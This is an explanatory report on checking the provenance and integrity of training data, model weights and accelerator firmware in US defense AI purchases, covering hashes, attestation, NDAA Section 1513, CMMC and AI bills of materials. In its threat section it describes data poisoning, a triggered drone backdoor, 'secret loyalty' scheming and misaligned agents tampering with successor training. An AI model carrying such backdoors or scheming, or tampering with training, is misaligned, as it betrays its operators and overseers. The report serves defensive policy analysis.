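# Verifying the origin and integrity of training data, model weights and accelerator firmware in defense AI procurement

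## What a defense buyer receives and how it can be checked

In defense AI procurement, armed forces and defense ministries buy AI models and the computers that run them. Most sellers are commercial companies. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense (DoD), which the administration has called the War Department since 2025, announced agreements with eight of them, including OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA, to put their AI on its classified networks.

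A model of this kind consists mainly of weights, often billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. An engineer can read a program's source code and work out what it will do, but Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that looking at a model's weights is not enough to predict its behavior. The model runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Each accelerator starts up under firmware, low-level code that controls the chip from beneath the operating system and that the buyer usually cannot read. A careful buyer therefore asks about the integrity of everything in the delivery, meaning whether anyone has changed it without authorization, and about its provenance, meaning where it came from and what people did to it on the way.

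How much the buyer can check depends on what it receives. A hosted model runs on the machines of the supplier or a cloud company, and users reach it over a network, so they have no file to examine. DoD staff use ChatGPT and Grok this way through the GenAI.mil platform, which added both in August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Other models arrive as files. In *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate*, EdgeRunner AI (2026) announced a model it had fine-tuned on Army data to run on local machines with no outside connection.

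### One purchase, from data to updates

Suppose an army buys something similar for a headquarters with no internet connection: a language model with 70 billion weights, delivered with a server that has eight GPUs.

The developer, the company that trains the base model, gathers text from public websites and code repositories, buys more from data vendors and pays contractors to label examples. Anyone who can edit a public page can alter its text before the developer collects it. Data can also change without malicious intent. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a crawling service can change how it removes duplicates without issuing a new version number. Data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to make the model misbehave, has already happened outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recount in *AI Integrity* that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the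 Liberator planted text in public code repositories that went into the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

The developer trains the model on its own cluster or a rented one. Its staff can access the weights there, as can staff at the company renting out the cluster and anyone who breaks in. The weights change at every training step, so nobody has a stable copy to compare them with until training stops.

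The integrator, the company that holds the army's contract, next trains the model further on military documents, a step known as fine-tuning. These documents are mostly private, so an attacker generally needs an insider to reach them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that they also get less scrutiny than web data, since companies expect poisoned data from the internet and may underrate the danger from their own staff. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre and the firm Plexal note that fine-tuning may corrupt a model after it has passed its security checks.

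The finished weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. To serve more users at once, the integrator pays a specialist firm to compress them to roughly four bits each, or about 35 gigabytes. This compression, called quantization, means that the army runs a different file from the one the developer released. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in one popular compressed format. None of the publishers of the 198 that qualified had recorded enough for an outsider to recreate the file exactly. The problem is partly one of record-keeping, because the format has no field for the compiler and its settings. When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing settings for four of the repositories, they recreated seven of eight files bit for bit. The study covered public downloads, not defense deliveries, and an army could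 require the missing record in its contract.

The integrator also adds a lot of software to load the model and answer requests. Cesarano and Monperrus took 48 open-source projects as a typical set and found that they depended on 11,508 further packages.

The server travels by another route. The chipmaker writes the GPU firmware, and the server maker assembles the machine and adds more firmware. A distributor, a freight company and perhaps a warehouse then hold it before it reaches the army. Any of them could swap a part or try to rewrite the firmware. The weights come by courier on an encrypted drive. New weights, drivers and firmware follow for years, and each update is handled by some of the same organizations.

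Few organizations could draw this map for their own systems. In the Oxford and Plexal work, 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The survey behind the workshop had only 18 respondents, from 13 organizations, so the figure is rough.

### The tools for checking

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. The army's technicians compute the hash of the file on the drive and compare it with the one the integrator sent separately.

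A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular file. If the integrator signs the weights, the technicians can confirm that someone holding the integrator's key approved them, no matter who carried the drive.

Attestation extends the idea to running hardware. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a process in which hardware signs a set of securely stored measurements and the requester validates both the signature and the measurements. A measurement here is a hash of the code the chip loaded. When the server starts, each of the eight GPUs sends the technicians a signed report of its firmware, as NVIDIA's H100 can, and they compare the report with values the chipmaker publishes.

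Every such check depends on a root of trust, the part of a chip that everyone has to assume is correct. According to NIST's entry *roots of trust*, these components are "inherently trusted" and must therefore be secure by design. If the circuit that protects a GPU's signing key has a flaw, an attacker could forge that GPU's report without the technicians noticing.

A chain of custody is a record of who has handled an item. The term comes from the handling of evidence, where the record covers each person who handled the item, the date and time, and the purpose of each transfer, according to NIST's entry *chain of custody*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also applies the term to equipment and systems. For the imagined purchase, it would be a log that tracks the drive from the compression firm to the headquarters. Evidence is supposed to stay unchanged, but nearly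 everyone who holds a model changes it, so a useful log also has to state what each holder changed.

### Three questions that people confuse

Hashes and signatures can show whether a file is the one the supplier sent. They don't show how the supplier made it or whether it is safe to use, but a buyer can easily mistake a passed check for assurance on those questions too.

An employee of the integrator could slip poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data and give the model a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The integrator, unaware, would hash the weights, sign them and ship them. At the headquarters, the hash would match and the signature would be valid, because the file is exactly the one the integrator sent. The army would learn nothing from the match about the fine-tuning data or what the model will do when the trigger is present.

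This has happened with ordinary software. In early 2026, attackers compromised the automated system that builds LiteLLM, a widely used AI software package, and published a release that stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed it. Cesarano and Monperrus write that the signatures were valid because the legitimate build system had produced the release.

An outsider can verify which source code a conventional program came from by rebuilding it and comparing hashes, provided that compiling the same code in the same environment produces identical bytes. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, pass this test. Two runs of the same AI training procedure, however, end in different weights, because the order in which GPUs finish their work and the rounding of numbers vary slightly, and these differences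 compound over millions of steps. A mismatch after retraining therefore proves nothing about the model's origin, and an attacker who controls the training cluster can attach valid records to a poisoned model.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose using hashes to check the steps that produce identical output when repeated, in which they include quantization, and reserving attestation for training itself. This looks sensible, though Liu and Tsai show that quantization produces identical output only if somebody fixes or records the compiler settings.

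Even a complete and honest account of how the supplier made the model does not prove that the model is safe. The supplier can truthfully list every website it used, but a page on one of those sites may still be poisoned.

### Who would tamper with a model, and why

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or wasteful of computing power. They consider this fairly easy to catch, because the losses appear in ordinary performance tests. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker's interests, and it varies in severity. The mildest form is a systematic political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find, since it can stay inactive through every test. Their military example is a drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker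 and then fails to engage the target. The most serious form is what they call a secret loyalty, in which the model schemes for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. They judged that the models of the time could not do this but might be able to before long.

According to Banerjee and Aarne, the main way to compromise a model is to poison its data, during either the original training or fine-tuning. Filters offer limited protection. A backdoor might take only 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens (fragments of words). If the developer's filter removes 99.9% of all poisoned data, the attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion. Crude tampering with finished weights worries Banerjee and Aarne less, because it leaves visible traces. They are more concerned about a swap, in which someone trains a poisoned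 model separately and replaces the real one with it. Hashes are good at stopping this attack, provided that the army has a trustworthy hash to compare against.

They consider four kinds of attacker:

- Nation-states are the most likely, with the money, the skill and a record of comparable operations. The risk of exposure and retaliation holds them back somewhat.
- Insiders are moderately likely. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, but junior engineers with daily access to the training data are on the list too.
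- Misaligned AI agents, meaning systems with goals that their developers did not intend, might tamper with the training of their successors. This was a concern about the near future.
- Terrorist organizations are moderately likely to try and less likely than states to succeed. Their means confine them mostly to poisoning public data.

These are judgments, not counts of incidents. The list omits criminals because corrupting a model earns less than ransomware or theft. That reasoning seems right for the weights, but it is less reassuring for the whole delivery, because the LiteLLM attackers went after credentials, which are valuable to thieves. The analysis also concentrates on data and weights, while the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre includes altered firmware in its list of hardware risks.

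### The advice of eight agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) first published guidance on these risks in October 2025. In March 2026 it issued a revised version jointly with national cyber agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance is meant for any organization that builds or buys AI, but it is not binding. An American defense buyer's legal duties come from statute and contract rules.

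*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which New Zealand's NCSC-NZ also published, states that a hash or signature on a dataset "only verifies integrity against the source" and does not cover changes made before publication. The agencies apply hashes and signatures to models too. Methods that would show every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development.

In the meantime, the agencies recommend that buyers require an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of a system's models, datasets, software and their origins. The Australian Signals Directorate's list of changes (2026) shows two further recommendations, that organizations hold outside data on isolated machines and test it before use, and that they test a model's performance at the start and periodically afterwards. These measures are worth taking and would probably expose sabotage, but they are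 weaker against a backdoor, which the agencies describe as leaving the model "performing normally otherwise". The agencies also suggest that users build a model from its components and confirm the result with a checksum. That can work for packaging but not reliably for training, because repeated runs usually produce different weights.

In the Atlantic Council brief *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, Sherman (2025) similarly finds that established practices such as access controls and encryption cover many of the risks to AI data, but do not address the newer problems of poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks.

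The agencies say little about hardware. They acknowledge that accelerators add drivers and firmware that an attacker could target, then advise readers to treat AI hardware "like any other integrated technology" by accepting only signed drivers and firmware, turning on verified boot (a check of the code as the machine starts), keeping logs and putting management traffic on a separate network. The list of changes records no revision to this part. The advice is fine as basic security practice, but it relies on signatures, and a signature on firmware shows that the chipmaker approved the code. The army would still have to learn from the chipmaker which firmware its eight GPUs should have, and take the chipmaker's word that the code is sound.

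## Section 1513 and the extension of supply-chain rules to AI

Congress, unlike the eight agencies, can make binding rules for American defense contracts, and it does so mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. Section 1513 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires DoD to write security requirements for AI and put them into contracts. It also requires DoD to build on its existing rules for hardware and software, most of which predate ChatGPT.

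### What DoD already checks

In 2011, after Senate investigators found counterfeit chips in military aircraft, Congress made contractors responsible for keeping fake electronic parts out of what they deliver. Large contractors must buy from the original manufacturer or its authorized dealers where they can, and must inspect and test parts they can't trace back to the factory. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contracts for DoD, reviews their purchasing systems. In the imagined army purchase, these rules would help to show that the server's eight GPUs are genuine, but no equivalent rule covers datasets or weights. The rules would also be less useful for detecting altered firmware on a genuine GPU. An unauthorized alteration can count as counterfeiting, but the usual tests check for recycled, relabeled or cloned chips, not for changed code.

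DoD is stricter about chips designed specially for military use. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, part of DoD, accredits the firms that design, make, package and test them. Commercial accelerators normally fall outside this program. NVIDIA's H100, for example, comes from a Taiwanese factory that serves the world market. The program covers only microelectronics, but a similar one for models would accredit the clusters and staff that train them.

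Other rules ban suppliers by name. The NDAA for fiscal year 2019 effectively barred the government from using Chinese telecommunications companies such as Huawei and ZTE (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Bidders must check what they already know about who made their equipment, but they don't have to commission an audit. In May 2026 DoD proposed a rule that would also require companies to report foreign ownership and influence before being awarded contracts above $5 million (National Law Review, *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC*, 2026). The rule would generally exempt commercial products and services, and many AI models are sold as such.

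In 2024, federal agencies began collecting a form for ordinary software on which a company executive confirms that the company's developers follow secure practices, such as recording where outside code came from. This form is also called an attestation, but it is signed by a person rather than a chip, and agencies mostly accept it without checking. It covers firmware but not training data or weights, although NIST later published a version of the underlying practices that covers both. In January 2026, the White House budget office let each agency decide whether to keep asking for the form.

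The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) comes closest to an outside inspection. It applies to contractors whose computers hold federal contract information or controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not classified). According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, companies assess themselves at Level 1 and in some cases at Level 2, accredited private assessors were due to certify many more firms at Level 2, and a DoD assessment center handles Level 3.

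CMMC assessors examine how a contractor protects information on its own systems, not the product. Kirsten Davies, DoD's chief information officer, criticized the program in September 2026 for not even mentioning how to protect a manufacturing line, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. The same gap exists for AI. An integrator that fine-tunes a model on military documents would probably fall under CMMC because of those documents. The developer that trained the base model on public web pages might hold no controlled information, in which case nobody would assess its cluster.

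### The clauses of Section 1513

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The definition at the end is the most important part for provenance. The requirements will cover every AI system that DoD acquires and "all associated components" of its development and deployment. The definition lists source code, model weights, details of the methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and the software used to evaluate the system. None of the older rules mentions weights or training data.

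The definition lists the parts of a model, but it does not name chips or firmware either. These could still count as associated components, and another clause mentions counterfeit parts, which suggests that Congress had hardware in mind. DoD could read the section as including or excluding them.

The framework must cover supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", as well as adversarial tampering and the theft or exposure of systems and data. It must also cover training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The clause on insider threats concerns only DoD's own workforce, although the people best placed to poison a model work for the developer or the integrator. DoD can extend the framework to them because the listed requirements are a minimum, but Congress did not require it to.

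All of these clauses name risks without specifying a form of proof. The section doesn't mention hashes, signatures, hardware attestation or bills of materials. Whether the army can demand the compression firm's compiler settings, or a list of the datasets behind the base model, therefore depends entirely on what DoD writes.

The framework must be risk-based, with security proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. DoD must prioritize the most capable systems, which would interest skilled hackers most. The top tier should have protection similar to that of national security systems, the legal category for computers that handle intelligence, command of forces, weapons or classified information.

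Giving priority to large general-purpose models makes sense as a defense against theft, since a frontier model is worth more to a thief than a small one, but it works less well against tampering. The backdoored drone in Banerjee and Aarne's example could run on a modest image-recognition model that no foreign intelligence service would bother to steal. The proportionality clause would let DoD put that model in a high tier because of the harm tampering could do, but the clause about priorities favors large general-purpose models.

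To implement the framework, DoD must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its rulebook for contracts, "or take other similar action". As far as feasible, it should draw on NIST's security publications and extend existing programs, including CMMC. Lawfare notes that the standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. Section 6601 of the same act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. Contractors would have to follow that guidance only if a contract clause required it.

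The requirements apply to any entity with a DoD contract or agreement under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI. In the imagined purchase, that is the integrator. The base model's developer, the data vendors and the compression firm have contracts with the integrator or with each other, not with the army. DoD normally binds such companies by requiring the main contractor to pass a clause down through its subcontracts.

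Other parts of the same act make this harder. Mondaq's *FY2026 NDAA Aims To Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests* describes Section 1821, which requires DoD to list the defense-specific clauses that may apply to commercial products and services. Section 1824 then bars DoD from requiring commercial subcontractors to accept any clause not on the list. If the list omits the AI security clause, that clause could bind the integrator but not the company that trained the model.

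Section 1513 also requires DoD to weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment, and to keep the trade-offs transparent. The clause doesn't specify how much weight to give each side. Basumallik and colleagues expect DoD to favor speed. They cite a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and told staff to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

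### A department-wide policy and a ban by origin

Section 1512 applies to DoD itself. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the section gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for all its AI. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and serialization attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in a model file so that the code runs when a user loads the file. It must also set standards for testing and auditing systems against unauthorized manipulation. DoD had to report to the armed services committees by August 31, 2026 on its current practice, including any unauthorized AI software in use and models from foreign countries of concern.

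Section 1533 also covers testing. It requires a common framework for assessing models, including their development documentation. Basumallik and colleagues note that the framework isn't due until June 2027, and that the mandatory assessments cover only systems with at least 500 DoD users a year. A model for one headquarters could easily have fewer users than that.

Section 1532 is the successor to the Huawei ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes it as a ban on acquiring or using AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer (the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek), China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The defense secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, training and evaluation, and for some national security work such as counterterrorism.

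Such a ban is harder to apply when a model no longer carries its maker's name. DeepSeek publishes weights that anyone can download, retrain and release under another name. In 2025 the American company Perplexity did this openly, turning DeepSeek's R1 into a model called R1 1776. DeepSeek has also published a model that started from American weights. It took a 70-billion-weight version of Llama, made by the American company Meta, and trained it further on text that R1 had written. A developer could also train a new model from scratch on R1's output, and the two models would then share no weights.

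A buyer applying Section 1532 has to know which weights a model started from, who trained it at each stage, and which other models generated part of its training data. DoD can't rely on a list of banned hashes, because any retraining or compression produces a new hash. Tests on the finished file may give clues to its ancestry. Otherwise the buyer depends on the supplier's records, so enforcement of Section 1532 depends on how accurate those records are. A seller who downloaded a renamed model in good faith could break the ban without knowing it.

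### The June deadlines and the CMMC suspension

DoD had 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to put the Section 1512 policy in place and update the congressional defense committees on Section 1513. The framework itself had no deadline. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's client note, contrasts this with CMMC, which Congress ordered in the fiscal year 2020 act and which took years to take effect.

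DoD owed the June update to the committees, and Section 1513 does not order DoD to publish it, so outsiders can't easily tell what DoD delivered. In July, Basumallik and colleagues treated the framework as still to come and encouraged experts to look for chances to comment on it. It is unclear whether DoD has since finished the framework or the Section 1512 policy. Until DoD issues the rules, a company selling it a model has only the definition of what they will cover.

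Four weeks after the June deadline, DoD suspended much of CMMC, the program that the framework is supposed to extend. CMMC's second phase was due to begin on November 10, 2026, and would have required many contractors that hold controlled information to be certified by private assessors. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* reports that two memos of July 13 put this and all later milestones on hold "until further notice". The memos also directed contracting officers to remove requirements for private Level 2 certification and for Level 3 from open solicitations and existing contracts.

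Contractors still have to protect the information because the DFARS clause on safeguarding defense information and reporting incidents remains in force. DoD checks compliance through contractors' self-assessments and some assessments of its own. A false self-assessment can be expensive. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace over claims that they had been paid while knowingly falling short of cybersecurity requirements, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government did not allege a specific breach.

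This is a slow check on AI suppliers, though. The ILC allegations went back to January 2018. Investigators in that case could compare the companies' statements with plans and controls that should have existed on paper, but they might have nothing to compare with a supplier's false statement about its training data.

The suspension doesn't cancel Section 1513. Congress told DoD to build on CMMC only as far as feasible, and DoD can still write a separate DFARS clause. But the plan loses, at least for now, a ready supply of outside inspectors, who would have needed new skills anyway to judge a training pipeline. DoD has also announced that CMMC will switch to a newer revision of the NIST standard behind it, but hasn't given a date.

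The review may still produce something that suits AI better. Davies told a conference in September that DoD wanted to move away from "point-in-time assessments", and that compliance does not equal security. Continuous checks would suit a model that receives new weights and firmware for years. They would need evidence that a machine can collect and compare, such as signed hashes, which a yearly questionnaire does not provide. By late October the CMMC task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The second phase was still on hold in mid-November.

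### New bills in Congress

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies with DoD agreements for AI worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to tell DoD who has access to their model weights and training, and report suspected sabotage of data or models. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability.

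This would fill the gap that Section 1513 leaves around suppliers' own staff, but it would still rely on self-reporting by each company, and the accompanying security guidance would be voluntary. The largest developers could well meet the threshold, since DoD signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies in 2025. A small integrator that fine-tunes a model for one headquarters almost certainly would not, even though it is the last to handle the weights.

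An earlier Gillibrand bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), describes the risks more completely. It would define a reportable incident to include poisoned training or fine-tuning data, altered checkpoints (saved copies of a model during training), tampered update mechanisms, and a compromised hardware supply chain. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee on June 2. The Banks–Gillibrand bill was still a proposal when Vincent wrote about it on October 8. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, though senators could try to add either one to the next NDAA.

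The NDAA for fiscal year 2027 is unfinished. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate drafts as of July and lists no provision that would rewrite Section 1513. The House draft would set up a DoD-wide program for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and let the department ban certain AI platforms and remove them from its systems. It would also require even small electronics purchases to come from authorized manufacturers or dealers. The Senate draft includes security standards for AI agents and grants to help small firms comply with CMMC. The House passed its version on July 22, but a vote to open debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In November, Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act at the same time as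 the defense spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

### The British alternative

The UK Ministry of Defence applies its AI rules to its own staff first. JSP 936, a directive it published in November 2024, sets requirements for AI across a system's life, from data and development to testing, security and use, and makes named senior officers responsible for seeing that their organizations meet them. The requirements reach suppliers through their contracts. One clear advantage over the American approach is that somebody inside the ministry has to answer for accepting a model with poor records. But the directive doesn't give suppliers a certificate they can earn once and show to every buyer, and what they have to hand over depends largely on what each project team knows to ask for.

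### Strict rules or fast purchases

Companies that want lighter rules can point to real compliance costs. At a House hearing in November 2026, Lyndon Lattie, the head of a five-person firm, said it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass a Level 2 assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that when DoD suspended the second phase, it said CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defense work. More than half of the over 1,100 responses to DoD's request for comments supported the pause. AI developers also have plenty of commercial customers who don't impose these requirements, and if the developers decline to sell to the army, it gets an older model or none.

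Part of the cost came from applying the rules too broadly. Witnesses at the hearing complained that DoD marks too much information as controlled, so a firm has to secure an entire data package to protect a small part of it. Lattie wanted DoD to keep the same standard but focus it on the information that matters. An AI clause could have the same problem if it required full documentation for every dataset and model regardless of use.

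In a summer 2026 survey by the assessment company Redspin, 78.2% of respondents already had CMMC certification or were still working toward it, and only 23.3% of prime contractors were relaxing their demands on subcontractors, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin sells these assessments, so its figures deserve some caution, but they suggest that prime contractors may keep asking for outside proof even while DoD does not.

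Supporters of strict rules can point to the threat. Banks argues that adversaries are working to exploit "any weak link" as DoD expands its use of frontier AI, and Gillibrand warns of catastrophic consequences if the department deploys the technology without guardrails. A more practical argument applies to AI more than to most products. If a developer keeps no copy of a training set, DoD can't find out later what was in it, whereas it can inspect a contractor's network next year almost as well as today.

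This favors settling the record-keeping rules first and leaving the expensive inspections for later. Developers could hash their training files and save their compression settings at little cost as they work. DoD could require this of small integrators as well as large developers, without waiting for the CMMC review to end. The requirement would give later inspectors records to check, though it would not catch a dishonest supplier.

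## A notional targeting system under the Pentagon's software buying rules

Until DoD turns Section 1513 into contract clauses, an office that buys AI must use the department's existing rules for software. DoD's preferred route is the Software Acquisition Pathway, which is meant to deliver software in quick, repeated releases. The office writes its strategies for contracting, testing, security and support in the planning phase, and developers build and release the software in the execution phase.

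In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the planning rules give an office enough direction when the software is AI. They invented two programs for the study because they had no real one to follow.

The first, Targeting AI, combines optical imagery, radar and signals intelligence and recommends targets to a human operator, who makes the final decision. It runs on local machines with poor or no connectivity, much like the model in the imagined army purchase. The second is a conventional flight planner, which works out fuel-efficient routes from aircraft data, airspace restrictions and weather. The planner doesn't learn from data, so if a gap affects only the targeting system, the cause is probably its use of AI rather than general vagueness in the pathway.

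### Five episodes and their scores

Lugo and Davis took both programs through five planning episodes: obtaining and labeling data, designing tests, securing and tracing releases, managing the system after delivery, and arranging human oversight. They chose these from ten candidates because they covered the points where AI was likely to strain the rules. Each episode had a matching concern, such as whether the rules support traceability. One of the two, who had worked in defense acquisition, then compared the targeting system's needs with DoD instructions, service regulations and supplementary guidance, and gave each concern one of three codes:

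- Explicit means that the rules contain a direct mandate, an assigned role, a trigger for a decision or a specific content requirement.
- Partial means that relevant guidance exists but lacks the detail an office needs to manage the risk in a repeatable way.
- Absent means that there is no meaningful guidance and the office has to work it out alone.

The targeting system received one explicit code, four partial codes and no absent ones.

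| Concern | Code | What the rules provide | What is missing or weak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data governance and rights | Partial | Protection of sensitive data and early planning for rights to use it | Minimum content on provenance, labeling quality and dataset versions |
| Testing and evaluation | Explicit | A required test strategy, plus separate DoD guidance on testing AI | The AI guidance sits outside the core testing rules |
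| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Security planning, supply-chain reviews and repeated assessments | A record linking each release to its data, model, software and configuration |
| Lifecycle management | Partial | Monitoring after purchase and control of updates | Triggers for retraining and renewed approval, and a standard way to detect declining performance |
| Human oversight | Partial | Principles on accountability and intended use | A required review or standard decision criteria |

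Even the "explicit" code depends on the office finding the separate guidance. An office that misses it might test the model like ordinary software. Lugo and Davis judged the rules generally sufficient for the flight planner in every episode, but they did so in prose, without assigning codes. The comparison is therefore less exact than it appears, since the flight planner might also have received a "partial" or two if they had coded it.

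### Tracing a release back to its data

The rules cover the security side of traceability fairly well, since program managers must plan for security throughout a system's life and assess their suppliers and tools. But no rule clearly requires a record linking a fielded release to the dataset versions, training settings, weights, software dependencies and machine configuration used to build it.

Suppose the targeting system starts to misidentify vehicles after an update. Without that record, the office may be unable to tell whether the cause is a software exploit, poisoned data, an altered model or a bad component from another supplier. It also can't be confident that an earlier version is good before going back to it. The flight planner mostly avoids this problem because its code is under ordinary version control and its data come from established official sources.

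The data episode also showed that an office could follow the rules behind its protection plan and still have no record of where a dataset came from. The plan can cover training data and weights, but the rules are mainly about preventing theft and compromise. Lugo and Davis recommend an AI branch of the pathway, with a required annex on training data and a mandatory chain of records from data to weights.

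A paper exercise can't show how often real offices leave these records out, because an experienced team could demand them without a rule and a careless one could ignore a rule. It also can't show whether suppliers would refuse, what the records would cost, or whether they would have explained an actual failure. Only one person did the coding, so nobody knows how far a second analyst would have agreed, and "partial" is a broad category. The four partial codes are also weak evidence about the pathway as a whole, because Lugo and Davis picked episodes where they expected trouble. The finding on traceability is more reliable than the scores, since anyone can search the instructions to confirm that the requirement is missing.

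Some of those instructions have changed since Lugo and Davis compiled their list in November 2025. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction issued under the administration's name for DoD, took effect on September 8. It requires machine-readable evidence of the components and build integrity of all software on DoD networks. It also calls for a "cryptographically verifiable chain of custody" for software, including firmware, that DoD develops, buys or operates.

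That is close to the missing record, but the instruction's definition of software does not mention weights or training data. A separate clause requires teams to record the models and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". That wording fits an AI coding assistant better than a targeting model that DoD buys. An office could read the instruction as covering weights and training data, but it would again be relying on its own interpretation.

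### DoD's security guide for AI

DoD also has AI-specific security advice that Lugo and Davis do not include in their list of documents. Its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) recommends controls (standard safeguards from the catalog for national security systems) for each stage of an AI system's life.

Binding DoD instructions require an official to authorize every DoD system before it operates. They also require a security assessment of each AI model, which goes into the authorization file. In the notional purchase, the server would need an authorization and the model would need an assessment, with or without the guide.

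The guide's list of controls is advisory. The people responsible for a system choose the controls they consider appropriate and feasible and document departures from their baseline, and the authorizing official judges the remaining risk. The one exception, in force since September, is the new instruction's rule that any AI tool used to write DoD's proprietary software must have been developed to the guide's requirements.

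DoD warns that an attacker could add poisoned examples to training data or change its labels. It recommends restricting access to the data, logging changes and monitoring training to confirm that the developer used the right data. It also wants documents on the data's origin and reliability, but sets no minimum for what they must contain.

The advice on third-party models is more specific and includes controls for provenance (SR-4), checking that the item is genuine and unaltered (SR-4(3)), supplier reviews (SR-6) and tamper detection (SR-9). The model's source and training background should go into the authorization file.

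No control on the list explicitly covers hashing. The closest are in the SI-7 family, which includes integrity checks and code authentication for models. Oddly, DoD lists SI-7(6), the control for cryptographic protection against changes, for the computers that host a model but not for the model itself. The whole family is listed under development, not deployment, although the army would want to check its weights on arrival and after every update. DoD's general baseline may still require such checks.

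Hardware gets the least attention. DoD warns about compromised hardware and recommends a supply-chain plan, supplier testing and a general control on firmware integrity. The standard catalog also has controls for verifying the boot process and protecting boot firmware, but DoD's list includes neither. DoD marks provenance and tamper detection for models only, so an office that followed the list literally could ask where its weights came from without asking the same about its GPUs.

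If Lugo and Davis had included the guide, traceability would probably still have been partial. The guide covers much of the relevant material, but an office can decline most of it, and the guide does not require a single record linking that material.

### The contents of an AI bill of materials

An AIBOM could serve as that record. CISA said in 2023 that software bills of materials should cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum contents for an AIBOM in May. The list's fields add to those for ordinary software, which CISA and partner agencies updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

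The G7 list is voluntary. The U.S. Army's *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024) applies to programs on the Software Acquisition Pathway, but it covers ordinary software, and the Army does not appear to have published a minimum list for AI.

The G7 fields fall into seven groups:

- The document: its author, version, date, file format, signature, the tool that produced it, the stage at which the author made it, and how the components relate to each other.
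- The system: its name, producer, version, date, components, inputs and outputs, intended use, how data moves through it and what happens to users' data.
- Each model: its name, identifier, version, date, producers, hash and hash algorithm, size and architecture, inputs and outputs, training methods, license and links to documentation. A description covers known limitations and the models it came from.
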